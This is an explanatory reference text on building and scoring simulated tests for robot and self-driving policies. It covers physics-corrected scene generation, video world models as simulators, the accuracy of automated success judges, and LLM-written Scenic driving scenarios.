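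SceneSmith's designs contain many coordinates, unlike RoboLab's plans. The designer specifies a position and an angle on a particular surface, such as a shelf, and the software works out the height. The designer can also inspect images of the room, measure collisions and correct its own mistakes before handing over the design. Other tools create arrangements that would be tedious to specify by hand. One drops objects into a bowl or basket and lets them settle. Another makes piles, such as the dirty dishes that Pfaff and colleagues put in a kitchen sink, and a mug in such a pile is a much harder test than a mug on its own.

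### Making the objects

For most rigid objects, SceneSmith generates a picture from a text description, cuts out the object and reconstructs it as a 3D mesh. A vision-language model uses views of the mesh from six sides to estimate the object's material and mass. Separate software breaks the shape into simple convex pieces, which a physics engine can test for contact efficiently.

An object made on demand is unlikely to have appeared in a policy's training data. Pfaff and colleagues consider this an advantage for testing, and it addresses the overlap that made LIBERO scores misleading. But the reconstruction can go wrong. A request for a low media console produced one fused to a television, which a validator rejected. The validator also rejects chairs with missing legs and cupboards with open doors, since generated cupboards have no hinges and the doors could not be closed.

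Current methods for turning text into 3D models do not reliably produce working joints, according to Pfaff and colleagues. SceneSmith therefore takes cabinets, drawers and appliances from a library of ready-made models called ArtVIP. In the running example, it could make a new mug for every scenario but would have to reuse the dishwashers in the library. A policy might then be tested on a hundred different mugs but with the same door hinge each time.

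### Correcting the physics

The designer doesn't have to make every placement physically exact, because SceneSmith corrects the scene afterwards. It first looks for the smallest set of movements that separates all overlapping objects:

$$\min_{\mathbf{p}} \|\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{p}_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(i,j) \ge \epsilon \ \text{ for every pair } i \ne j$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_0$ holds the positions that the designer chose and $\mathbf{p}$ the corrected ones. The distance $d(i,j)$ between two objects is negative when they overlap, and $\epsilon$ is a hundredth of a millimetre. The optimiser does not change the angles, since turning an object to make room could make it tip over later.

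The simulator Drake then applies gravity until everything settles. Finally, the software deletes furniture that has tipped over and small objects that have dropped to the floor or passed through it. If the tester asked for a mug at the edge of the counter and the mug falls off while settling, the finished scene won't include it.

### How well the finished rooms hold up

Pfaff and colleagues tested SceneSmith on 210 prompts, 179 for single rooms and 31 for houses. They added collision shapes and masses to the outputs of five earlier systems, because none of those systems had been designed for physics simulation. An object counted as colliding if it overlapped another by more than a millimetre, and as stable if it moved less than a centimetre and barely rotated during five simulated seconds.

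| System | How it sets positions | Objects per room | Colliding | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | learned arrangements, then an optimiser | 22.7 | 20.6% | 45.2% |
| Holodeck | relations, then a constraint solver | 23.0 | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| I-Design | relations, then a backtracking search | 13.0 | 3.0% | 60.8% |
| SceneWeaver | one agent that revises its design | 13.5 | 12.5% | 37.3% |
| LayoutVLM, small asset library | coordinates and relations, then an optimiser | 11.2 | 25.9% | 19.4% |
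| LayoutVLM, large asset library | the same | 14.2 | 28.9% | 8.1% |
| SceneSmith | agents that revise, then physics correction | 71.1 | 1.2% | 95.6% |

Using a solver to position objects doesn't guarantee a stable room. Holodeck uses one, but about two thirds of its objects moved when gravity was switched on. Its solver was designed to make rooms look right, and the test used collision shapes that Pfaff and colleagues had added. A newer language model did not fix the problem. When Pfaff and colleagues reran HSM with GPT-5.2, collisions rose from 20.6% to 31.8%. Holodeck's collisions fell slightly, from 12.3% to 10.8%, but its share of stable objects also fell.

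Much of SceneSmith's lead in stability probably comes from its final correction, which separates overlapping objects, lets the rest settle and deletes the fallen ones before stability is measured. Pfaff and colleagues tested six reduced versions, but none left out this step, so how much it contributes is unknown. The results are weaker for houses, where 79.8% of objects were stable. Roughly 40 of the 214 objects in an average house therefore shift after the simulation starts.

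A tester also needs the room to match the prompt, and SceneSmith only partly achieves this. In automatic checks, it met 82.9% of the requirements for the number of objects and 67.6% of those for how objects were placed relative to each other, compared with 30.6% on relations for the best earlier system. These checks rely on a vision-language model, and Pfaff and colleagues acknowledge that they make errors in both directions. But if the figure for relations is roughly right, about one in three requested relations is missing. A scene meant to have a mug behind a box could be stable but leave the mug in plain view, and the robot could then pass the test without having to find a hidden object.

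In a study, 205 people found SceneSmith's rooms more realistic than those of the earlier systems in 92.2% of comparisons. They also preferred the full version to one that used library objects in 63.8% of comparisons, to one without the asset validator in 63.0%, and to one whose agents couldn't see the room in 61.5%. Library objects also raised the collision rate from 1.2% to 7.4%, apparently because their meshes gave poorer collision shapes.

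People chose rooms made with the critic over rooms made without it in 51.8% of comparisons, too close to half to count as a preference. Rooms made without the critic held 54 objects instead of 71 and cost far less to produce. Participants judged realism and how well a room fitted its prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the critic makes a room a better test.

### Using a video model as the simulator

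Someone has to model every object that a physics engine simulates, and soft objects, liquids and people are especially hard to simulate. A world model avoids most of this work. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens after a given action, usually as video. The policy chooses its next movement from the predicted camera images, the world model predicts the images that follow, and the cycle repeats.

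*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Google DeepMind. The researchers further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current images and a series of planned robot poses, and predicts what the robot's four cameras will see. All four views go into one tiled picture so that they stay consistent.

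New test scenes can be made without 3D modelling by editing a photograph of the table. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, follows a written request to, for instance, add a toy or change the background. Another version of Veo 2 then generates the three missing camera views. A user could request a full mug of coffee as easily as an empty one, but whether the coffee would spill realistically depends on what the video model has learned from its training videos.

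The method is especially useful for tests that would be dangerous to stage. Choromanski and colleagues generated hazardous scenes and ran their strongest policy in them. The robot in the video touched a person's hand on its way to the block when it was told "Quick, grab the red block!" It closed a laptop lid on a pair of scissors when it was told to close the laptop. The team recreated these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

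The predicted videos contain errors. In one, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The videos generally depict contact with small objects poorly, which is a problem for testing a robot whose main job is to pick things up. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, which is probably too short for a robot to open a dishwasher, fetch a mug and put it in the rack. Choromanski and colleagues describe generating consistent videos of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

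A physics engine also stores the position of every object, so a predicate such as In(mug, rack) can read it directly. A video model produces only images, so human raters watched the videos and decided whether each episode had succeeded.

### How well the predictions match real robots

Choromanski and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the policies accurately. The researchers then tested their strongest policy in altered scenes, each of which they also rebuilt in the real world. They added small or large soft toys as distractions, changed the background, or told the robot to handle an object it had never seen. The video model correctly predicted that the distractions would affect the policy least and the unfamiliar object most.

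To measure mistakes in ranking, they used a score called the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

For a comparison of policies, $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the predictions put $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If two policies have real success rates of 60% and 50% and the model reverses them, the score is 0.10. Reversing two policies that are almost equally good therefore raises the score only slightly. The score was 0.06 for the different kinds of altered scene.

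The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success in those scenes was 0.86, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line. Later projects report higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) combines a faster video model with a vision-language model that scores the episodes, and reports a correlation of 0.989 with evaluations on real robots.

Correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted success rates are accurate. If a world model halved every policy's true success rate, the correlation would still be 1. Choromanski and colleagues found that their predicted rates were too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in its world model than in reality, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it compared made tasks easier for the policies. Because the errors go in both directions,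 testers can't apply a standard correction. They need real trials to learn which way a particular model errs before they can interpret a predicted pass rate of, for example, 70%.

The errors can also be largest for the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two world models with the LIBERO simulator, running eight policies from the same 300 starting states. An adapted version of the video model Wan2.2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO, but it underestimated the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points. Errors on those policies matter most to a developer choosing between good versions of a policy. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average, about as much as two independent sets of 300 episodes would differ by chance. However, this only shows close agreement with LIBERO, whose physics may differ from a real kitchen's.

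Most of these comparisons used favourable conditions. The interactive simulator's tests used starting positions like those in its training data. The comparison in *Persistent Robot World Models* had only five real trials for each combination of three tasks and three policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. For example, a policy might seem to grasp a mug only because the video model tends to show grasps succeeding.

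Another survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), concludes that video models' predictions are useful for ranking policies even when the predicted success rates don't match the real ones. Ranking is enough for choosing between policies, but to find failures, a developer needs the simulated robot to fail in the same scenarios as the real one. Suppose a real robot spills every full mug and handles every empty one, and so passes six of the twelve mug scenarios. A video model in which coffee never spills but the robot always fails at closed doors would also give six passes out of twelve. The overall score would match the real one, but the developer would work on how the robot handles doors instead of on the spilling.

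*GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets a standard closer to what a tester needs, in which a world model should preserve real-world risks as well as the ranking and the success rates. Its main measure is still a correlation between success rates. The best available check on an individual failure is to rebuild the scene and run the real robot, as Choromanski and colleagues did for the hand and the scissors.

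## Deciding automatically whether the robot succeeded

Without success checks, a tester who runs a thousand generated scenes gets recordings but no results. Yang and colleagues run every RoboLab task ten times. At that rate, a thousand scenarios make 10,000 episodes, and watching them all would take 83 hours if each lasts thirty seconds. Someone would have to repeat this after every change to the policy. A single handwritten rule won't work for the whole batch. In(mug, rack) fits the twelve mug scenarios, but a scenario in which the robot must first clear out the clean plates needs another rule.

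Builders automate the decision in three ways. They have a language model write code that checks the simulator's state, they show the recording to a vision-language model, or they give an agent tools to inspect both the state and images of it.

### Code that tests the state

For the mug, the code might require In(mug, rack), an open gripper and a mug that has stopped moving. The code runs almost instantly, gives the same answer every time and reads exact positions that a camera may not show. It typically errs by passing an episode in which the robot met the written conditions in an unacceptable way. If the robot lets go of the mug 30 cm above the rack and the mug comes to rest among the plates, all three conditions hold. A rigid simulated mug can't break, so nothing in the final state shows that it fell.

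Published benchmarks contain errors of this sort. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how robot programs are tested, describes an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs and four design limitations. One check counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. Other bugs affected the instructions or the starting states. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on a group of LIBERO-PRO tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last place to first.

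The checking code can also require something the instruction leaves out. The survey cites an analysis of 413 failed episodes by one strong agent, which traced 79 of them to a condition missing from the instruction and 19 to a check that contradicted it, so almost a quarter of the recorded failures are weak evidence of the agent's skill. A generator makes the same mistake if its instruction is "put the mug in the dishwasher" and its check also requires a closed door.

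When one language model writes both the instruction and the check, a single misreading of the command can affect both. If the model takes "load the dishwasher" to mean one mug, it will write a one-mug instruction and a one-mug check. Yang and colleagues looked for mismatches between instruction and code in RoboLab's generated tasks, but this error produces no mismatch, so somebody has to compare both with the original command to find it.

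### A model that watches the episode

A vision-language model receives the instruction and a video or series of frames, and answers whether the robot succeeded. It needs no new code for each scenario, and it works equally well on recordings of real robots and on videos from a world model. Genie Sim uses one to score its generated tasks and explain each verdict. Its errors tend to come from what the camera doesn't show clearly. From across the kitchen, a mug standing in the rack looks much like one still in the gripper's fingers, and coffee on the floor of the dishwasher may not be visible.

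*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, twelve real and two simulated. It scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and of failures judged correctly. Guessing gives 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved and poorly when it depended on contact. On a set of precise assembly tasks, none exceeded 0.60. The comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

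Part of the problem is that the important detail fills only a few dozen pixels. When Navasardyan and colleagues had a model first pick out the region needed to judge success and then judge a cropped image, the average score rose by 2.3 points. The score rose by 10.7 points on one of the two simulated sources but fell by 2 on the other. A tester working in a simulator can more simply put an extra camera inside the dishwasher.

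Training a judge specifically to assess robots doesn't reliably make it more accurate. *Guardian* (2025) describes a model trained to detect robot failures, which recognised 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones on test sets its developers chose. In the FailBench comparison, Guardian's balanced scores were 0.85 and 0.74 on the two sources its own developers had released, but between 0.50 and 0.70 on the other eleven sources that allowed such a score. *RoboJev* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a newer judge on 268 unseen episodes from the same model of robot it was trained on. On 459 episodes from other laboratories and robots, its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure) was 0.890, against 0.900 for the same model before robot training. A tester should therefore measure a judge's accuracy on their own robot and scenes, whatever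 the published figure.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a false pass, in which the judge accepts a failure, is worse for a tester than a false alarm, which someone can look into. Li and colleagues' survey found that vision-language judges tend towards false passes in the studies that report the direction. The judge in RoboTwin 2.0, a system that generates training data, passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Stricter instructions can reduce false passes but cause enough false alarms to cancel the benefit. With a general prompt, one judge passed 26.1% of failures on a set of pick-and-place clips. A prompt optimised on three demonstrations reduced this to zero, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

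When a batch of tests rewords the robot's instruction, the new wording can also change the judge's verdict. The survey cites a test in which GPT-5.1 scored recordings of real robots against paraphrased instructions. For 15.3% of the 613 recordings with changed vocabulary, it rated the same video a failure under one wording and a success under another. If a robot appears to fail when told to load "the cup" instead of "the mug", the new word may have affected only the judge. Giving the judge the same description of the goal, whatever the robot was told, removes this possibility.

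### An agent that gathers evidence

The judge that Pfaff and colleagues built for SceneSmith doesn't need a separate rule written for each task. It receives the task and the final state of the scene, and it can list the objects, measure the distance between any two, test whether one rests on another, and render views from the top and sides. To decide whether a fruit is on a plate, it checks every fruit against every plate. It relies on measurements first and uses images when the measurements are inconclusive, for instance about whether one object is inside another.

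But the verdicts are no longer guaranteed to be repeatable, as Pfaff and colleagues acknowledge. The agent also has to judge borderline cases itself, so it tends to err by applying standards inconsistently. It might accept a mug leaning out of the rack in one kitchen and reject it in the next. Because it sees only the final state, it would pass the mug dropped from 30 cm, as the code did.

Agents that build their own success tests can be wrong much more often. The survey describes one that had to make a success detector while practising simulated robot tasks. It calibrated the detector on 16 episodes, and 91% of the 699 successes the detector later declared were false. Letting an agent gather more evidence can help. In Fly-by-Code, a system for simulated flying robots, the agent could write small programs to move the camera or prod an object when the outcome was unclear, and false claims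 of completion fell from 25 to 5 in 60 trials.

### SceneSmith's 99.7% agreement

Pfaff and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human labels. They took 100 scenes, 25 for each of four pick-and-place tasks, and had the agent judge each scene in three states: before the robot moved, after an ordinary policy had tried the task, and after a deliberately weakened policy had tried it. They also labelled all 300 states by hand, and the agent agreed with 299 of the labels (99.7%). The one disagreement was over a fruit that had landed on the edge of a plate, which the person labelled a success and the agent a failure.

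Almost all of those states were failures. The ordinary policy succeeded 16 times and the weakened one 12 times, so only about 28 of the 300 states were successes. A judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed with people about 91% of the time. (This calculation and those in the next paragraph are this reference's own. They assume that no task was already complete at the start, which the scene prompts were written to ensure.)

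SceneSmith's judge did much better than that, missing at most one success and passing no failures. The evidence is stronger for failures than for successes. Even without the untouched scenes, which should be easy to judge, it correctly rejected about 171 failures, enough to put its false-pass rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. It was tested on fewer than thirty successes, so the share it recognizes could be as low as 82%. That would hardly matter for a weak policy, but one that truly succeeds 90% of the time could be measured at 74%. Only seven of the successes came from putting a cup in the sink, the task most similar to the dishwasher one.

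*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) uses a more demanding measure for this reason. It measures the share of real failures that a detector finds among episodes already marked as successes, so a detector that approves everything scores zero, however rare the failures are.

### Partial scores and event records

Even a perfect verdict of pass or fail leaves out most of what happened. RoboLab therefore breaks a task into subtasks, usually one per object, and divides each into four stages: grasping the object, holding it over the target, releasing it and having it end up in the right place. With the default equal weights, the score for $n$ such subtasks is

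$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{stages completed in subtask } k}{4}.$$

A robot that loads the mug but drops the plate right after picking it up scores (4/4 + 1/4)/2, or about 0.63. A robot that touches neither scores zero. Both fail the task, but the developer has a different problem to fix in each case.

The policy π0.5 completed only 13.5% of episodes on RoboLab's complex tasks, yet its failed episodes there scored 0.35 on average, compared with 0.13 on simple tasks. For a task with one object, a score of 0.13 is about half a stage, which suggests that the robot often failed before grasping the right object. The two averages don't measure skill directly, because a complex task with several objects offers more chances to earn partial credit.

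Event records catch errors in episodes that pass the success check. RoboLab records when the robot grasps a wrong object, drops something or hits something with its gripper. Yang and colleagues show an episode that passed even though the robot released a milk jug too early, so that it missed the bin, and then binned an orange that nobody had asked for. A tester could catch the dropped mug similarly, by recording its speed when it hit the rack. To catch spilled coffee, the tester would need to record any liquid that left the mug.

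Such records still need human decisions. For example, it may be harmless for a gripper to brush a plate but not a wine glass. Yang and colleagues also say their subtask scores do not work for open-ended jobs such as "clean up all the laundry", where a person has to judge the result.

More detailed results can also make failures easier to repair. In PyRUA-REAL, another study in Li and colleagues' survey, an agent revised robot programs after seeing reports of its trials. The revised programs succeeded in 15.3% of new layouts when the reports gave only basic outcomes, 45.8% when they gave the positions of the robot and objects, and 54.2% when they contained video and joint movements. The study covered four tasks with one development session for each kind of report, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

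### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate. Let $s$, the judge's sensitivity, be the share of real successes that it passes, and let $f$ be its false-pass rate, the share of real failures that it passes. The measured success rate is then

$$\text{observed rate} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

On its developers' test sets, Guardian has $s = 0.91$ and $f = 1 - 0.76 = 0.24$. If a robot really succeeds in 20% of the mug scenarios, the judge will report a success rate of 0.20 × 0.91 + 0.80 × 0.24, or 37.4%.

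| True success rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 20% | 37.4% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 90% | 84.3% |

The observed success rate is nearly twice the true rate for the weak policy and below the true rate for the strong one. Differences between policies also shrink, because the observed rate changes by only $s - f$ for each unit of change in $p$, so a real improvement of ten points appears as 6.7.

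A tester who knows both error rates can solve for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}.$$

The correction works only if the rates apply to the episodes being judged. Suppose $f$ is 0.30 on the tester's own scenes instead of 0.24. The robot that succeeds 20% of the time will then have an observed rate of 42.2%, which the correction will turn into 27%. A shift like this is plausible because the rate of false passes depends on how the robot fails. *Guardian* reports that its judge caught 96% of the failures in which the robot made no progress, compared with 76% of all failures.

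Improving the robot's policy can also change the judge's error rate. The survey describes a robot that sometimes left an object hovering over a tray instead of placing it. After its developers refined the controller, this happened far less often, and the share of episodes in which a fixed vision-language judge wrongly accepted a hovering object fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. But the judge accepted a larger share of the hovering failures that remained, 50.0% compared with 31.1% before. More of these objects hung below the tray's rim, where the judge rarely noticed the gap. Errors in 0.9% of episodes barely affect the overall success rate, but a tester relying on the judge to find the remaining hovering failures would miss half of them.

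To estimate a false-pass rate near 24% to within five points, a tester needs about 280 failed episodes labelled by people. The episodes should come from the policy under test, and the tester should calculate the rate for each group of scenarios as well as for the whole batch. If one failure in twenty is a spill and the judge can't detect spills, it can pass every spill and still have an overall false-pass rate of only 5%.

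## Generating driving tests from written descriptions

Developers of self-driving vehicles also turn sentences into simulated tests, and their field has formal terms for the steps in between. They use simulation partly because road testing would require so much driving. *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker et al., 2024) cites an estimate that self-driving vehicles would have to log over 11 billion miles to beat the error rate of human drivers, which would take today's fleets hundreds of years. Testers instead create rare, dangerous situations in a simulator, often the open-source CARLA. They call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle.

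### Words, ranges and fixed values

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, define three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. Here is one sentence at all three levels, with invented numbers:

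| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. |
| Logical | Car's speed: 20–50 km/h. Distance to the pedestrian when he or she comes into view: 5–30 m. Walking speed: 0.8–2.0 m/s. |
| Concrete | Car's speed: 40 km/h. Distance: 20 m. Walking speed: 1.4 m/s. |

Words that describe relations become conditions on the parameters. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck, so the truck's position along the lane must be greater than the car's. "From behind" means the van must block the car's view of the pedestrian at first. A logical scenario can also include a probability distribution for each range, or a relation between two parameters, such as lane width and curve radius.

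A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, and one logical scenario contains infinitely many. Its ranges partly determine whether the tests are fair. A car that travels at speed $v$, reacts after $t_r$ seconds and brakes at a rate $a$ stops within

$$s = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 40 km/h needs 13.3 m to stop, assuming a half-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², so it can stop for a pedestrian 20 m away but not one 10 m away. If speed and distance are spread evenly over the ranges in the table, about a quarter of the concrete scenarios leave too little room to stop.

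Whether a collision in that quarter is the policy's fault depends on when the scenario starts, which the original sentence doesn't specify. If it starts as the pedestrian steps out, with the car's speed already set, no policy could stop in time, and the scenario is invalid unless the car has room to swerve. If it starts 100 m earlier and the policy controls the speed, the collision is a real failure, because a careful policy would have slowed down beside the van.

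Two driving terms can confuse readers from robotics. A driving "scenario" has no success check. Once it has pass/fail criteria, it is a "test case" under the industry definition quoted in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). The term "concrete scenario" is also ambiguous, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix whole trajectories. The values in the table fix how the encounter begins, but the policy determines where the car goes next.

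Testers can also start from recordings. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes recording a drive, identifying the concrete scenarios in it and assigning each to a logical scenario whose parameter ranges contain its values. If no logical scenario fits, the testers have to write a new one.

### A program that describes many scenes

Scenic is a programming language that lets a tester write a logical scenario and its probabilities as a short program. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018) generated several different scenes of bumper-to-bumper traffic from one program of about 20 lines. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that such a program might specify how the gaps between cars are distributed and place the traffic jam at random on any three-lane road in a city. Fremont, Kim and colleagues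 (2020), in a paper also titled *Scenic*, extended the language to describe behaviour over time, so a pedestrian can start walking when a car comes near.

In simplified form, a program for the van might read:

```
van     = Van parked at the kerb
person  = Pedestrian behind van, walking speed Range(0.8, 2.0)
car     = Car in the nearest lane, speed Range(20, 50)
start person when car is within Range(5, 30) metres
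require that van hides person until then
```

The last line is a hard constraint that every scene drawn from the program must satisfy. Scenic samples details the program doesn't specify. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) lists vehicle models, colours and positions as examples. But as with Genie Sim's scene programs, sampling won't add a second pedestrian if the program has no line for one.

Language models can write Scenic programs from a description, as *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023) showed with GPT-4. But Elmaaroufi and colleagues counted fewer than 30 public examples of Scenic in 2024, so the models had seen very little of it in training.

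### ScenicNL and LeGEND

ScenicNL, built by Elmaaroufi and colleagues, got around this by separating the reasoning from the coding. Its input was over 500 self-driving vehicle collision reports, which companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model played three crash experts who debated which objects mattered, listed what the report left out, and proposed a probability distribution for each missing value. The model then wrote the program in parts, and the Scenic compiler returned errors for it to correct.

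About 90% of the resulting programs were syntactically correct, compared with 1% when the researchers simply asked a model for a program, 11% when they added examples and 26% when software restricted the model's output to permitted forms. The simpler methods received no compiler messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much the debating experts contributed.

The values the model fills in when a description omits them deserve more suspicion than the syntax. For one collision with a cyclist, the model gave the bicycle's speed a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If the unit is metres per second, as is usual in Scenic, the mean is 36 km/h, which is fast for a city cyclist. Almost no sample would fall below 25 km/h, so a policy that misjudges slow cyclists would pass the test.

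People rated how well the programs matched the reports, but only for the easy reports, which had a single moving road user. Many harder reports needed a road layout that CARLA's maps lacked. The example with the pedestrian and the moving car would not have counted as easy.

*LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paid more attention to variety. It started from 20 accident reports by the US road-safety agency NHTSA. GPT-4 first reduced each report to the vehicles' starting actions and the interactions between pairs of them, using a few verbs such as "brake" and "swerve left". A second prompt turned this list into a logical scenario. Some of the ranges the model suggested were impossible. For example, it placed one car at 0–5 m and another at 5–10 m in the same lane, where they could overlap before the simulation began. The software replaced invalid ranges with conservative defaults.

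The software then put Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, in control of the vehicle that had done least to cause the accident, so that the other vehicles would create the danger. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising scenarios and mixes and alters them, searched each logical scenario for collisions. Tang and colleagues gave each method 1,400 simulations and sorted the collisions by the actions that led to them.

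| Method | Collision scenarios | Types | Simulations until the last type appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGEND | 96 | 11 | 1,354 |
| LeGEND without the list of interactions | 28 | 2 | 982 |
| AV-Fuzzer, an earlier search method | 297 | 4 | 594 |
| Random scenarios | 64 | 2 | 642 |

AV-Fuzzer found three times as many collisions as LeGEND but far fewer types, so the number of collisions is a poor measure of how much a batch of tests reveals. Part of the gap arose because AV-Fuzzer had to use one road with a fixed number of vehicles. LeGEND was also limited, since the accidents took place only on straight and curved roads and the verbs described only vehicles. Tang and colleagues also bypassed Apollo's perception and gave it the position of every object, which removes most of the difficulty from a case such as a pedestrian hidden by a van.

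### How many programs run, and what they contain

Newer language models still do not reliably translate descriptions into programs on their own. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 123 descriptions from United Nations vehicle regulations, NHTSA and the CARLA Leaderboard, a driving benchmark. When Gemini 3 Flash was asked to write Scenic programs from them without further help, none of the programs ran. Providing a description of Scenic's rules raised the share that ran to 12%, and adding examples raised it to 47%.

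Gao and colleagues' system, Chat2Scenic, divides a description into the road layout, the ego vehicle's behaviour, the other objects and the restrictions. It writes the code for each part in that order, using the earlier parts as context, and retrieves three similar pieces of existing code as examples. With this method and step-by-step reasoning, 76% of the programs ran. When the system also retrieved passages from the documentation, the share fell to 57%.

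They ran two earlier systems on the same descriptions with the same language model. ChatScene assembles a program from stored pieces of code, while NL2Scenic, the system from *David vs. Goliath*, writes the whole program at once. If a program ran, a person then compared it with its description.

| System | Programs that ran | Match for moving objects | Match overall | Time per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
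| Chat2Scenic | 76.4% | 58.2% | 76.1% | 222 s |
| ChatScene | 30.1% | 7.5% | 36.7% | 10 s |
| NL2Scenic | 16.3% | 33.3% | 66.8% | 43 s |

The match scores cover a different set of programs for each system, because only programs that ran were scored. Even so, the best system's low score for moving objects is a serious weakness. Chat2Scenic's roads matched the text 91% of the time, but the danger in a driving scenario usually comes from what moves. If a program had the right street and the right van but the pedestrian never left the pavement, it would run without errors but barely test how the car responds to danger.

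*ScenicRules* (2026) describes a simpler method for turning collision reports into Scenic programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the structure of a Scenic program, the essential syntax and a few examples. Each program took about 30 seconds to generate and typically needed only minor human correction.

Another solution is to have the model write less code. Seceleanu, Fei and Nouri judged simulations produced directly by generative models to be inadequate. Their system, HASCO, compiles written scenes into simulation files through a more structured process. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses a small model, GPT-4o mini, to fill in a form about a crash, and ordinary code inserts the answers into a prepared Scenic template. On 50 crashes, the model's answers matched a person's for 100% of the entries about roads and weather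 and 97% of those about road users. These figures measure how accurately the model extracts information from a report, so they aren't comparable with Chat2Scenic's.

### Counting collisions

Developers looking for faults often measure a generator by how many crashes it causes. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses two language models. A cheaper model writes scenarios in bulk and receives the results of each run, and a stronger model advises it only when the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving. The system's collision rate averaged 90.79%, compared with 79.09% for PAFOT and 64.03% for ChatScene.

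A collision rate of 90% could mean that the generator is good at finding faults or that it produces crashes no driver could avoid. A generator that always has a pedestrian step out 5 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h will score close to 100%. Tang and colleagues mention earlier work that searched specifically for avoidable collisions, which are a more useful target. After rebuilding a crash, *CrashAgent* (2025) identifies who was responsible and generates a second version in which the ego vehicle behaves differently and avoids the collision. If this version runs successfully in the simulator, a policy could have passed the original test.

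*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds fairness into the description. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the gap falls below 3 m within two seconds". A language model drafts the scenario in this language, and a type checker must accept the draft. A compiler then determines which road user each clause may move, and computes the attacker's and the ego vehicle's movements in a fixed order. When the researchers removed that order, 41% of the cut-in scenarios became collisions with an ego vehicle that had not yet reacted.

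A separate program, the monitor, checks each finished scenario. Independent judges, which shared no code with the specification, found 203 of the 204 scenarios that the monitor accepted valid. This result is weak evidence of how often a first draft succeeds, because the count excludes the scenarios that the monitor rejected.

### What the source documents leave out

A test generated from a crash report is based on a real event. In one NHTSA case that Safa and colleagues rebuilt, a driver fell asleep on a two-lane road, drifted over the centre line and hit an oncoming car. A language model asked for dangerous situations might not suggest this scenario. The report also records the weather, the lanes and the direction of each vehicle.

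But investigators often don't know the speeds. If a report omits a speed, Safa and colleagues' software uses 10 m/s, which the template can vary from 8 to 12. If the report omits the other vehicle's direction, the software assumes oncoming traffic, the most dangerous case. Safa and colleagues made 2,000 random variants of each scenario, but varying a default speed doesn't reveal the actual one. Their published grammar lists only cars and trucks as road users, so it couldn't represent the pedestrian unless someone extended it.

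The researchers ran six kinds of scenario with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and counted traffic violations. The automatic counts ranged from one to three per scenario. They matched the counts of two human assessors in four scenarios, and in the other two, one assessor counted one fewer. The researchers did not compare their generator with any other. In one scenario, the script reproduced a brake failure that forced a vehicle into a junction, and a violation forced by the script doesn't measure how well Autoware drives.

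Most crash reports also describe human errors. A self-driving system doesn't fall asleep, but it may meet a driver who does, and LeGEND uses such cases by choosing the more passive vehicle. Reports about human drivers will rarely include mistakes specific to software, such as mistaking a person on a poster for a pedestrian.

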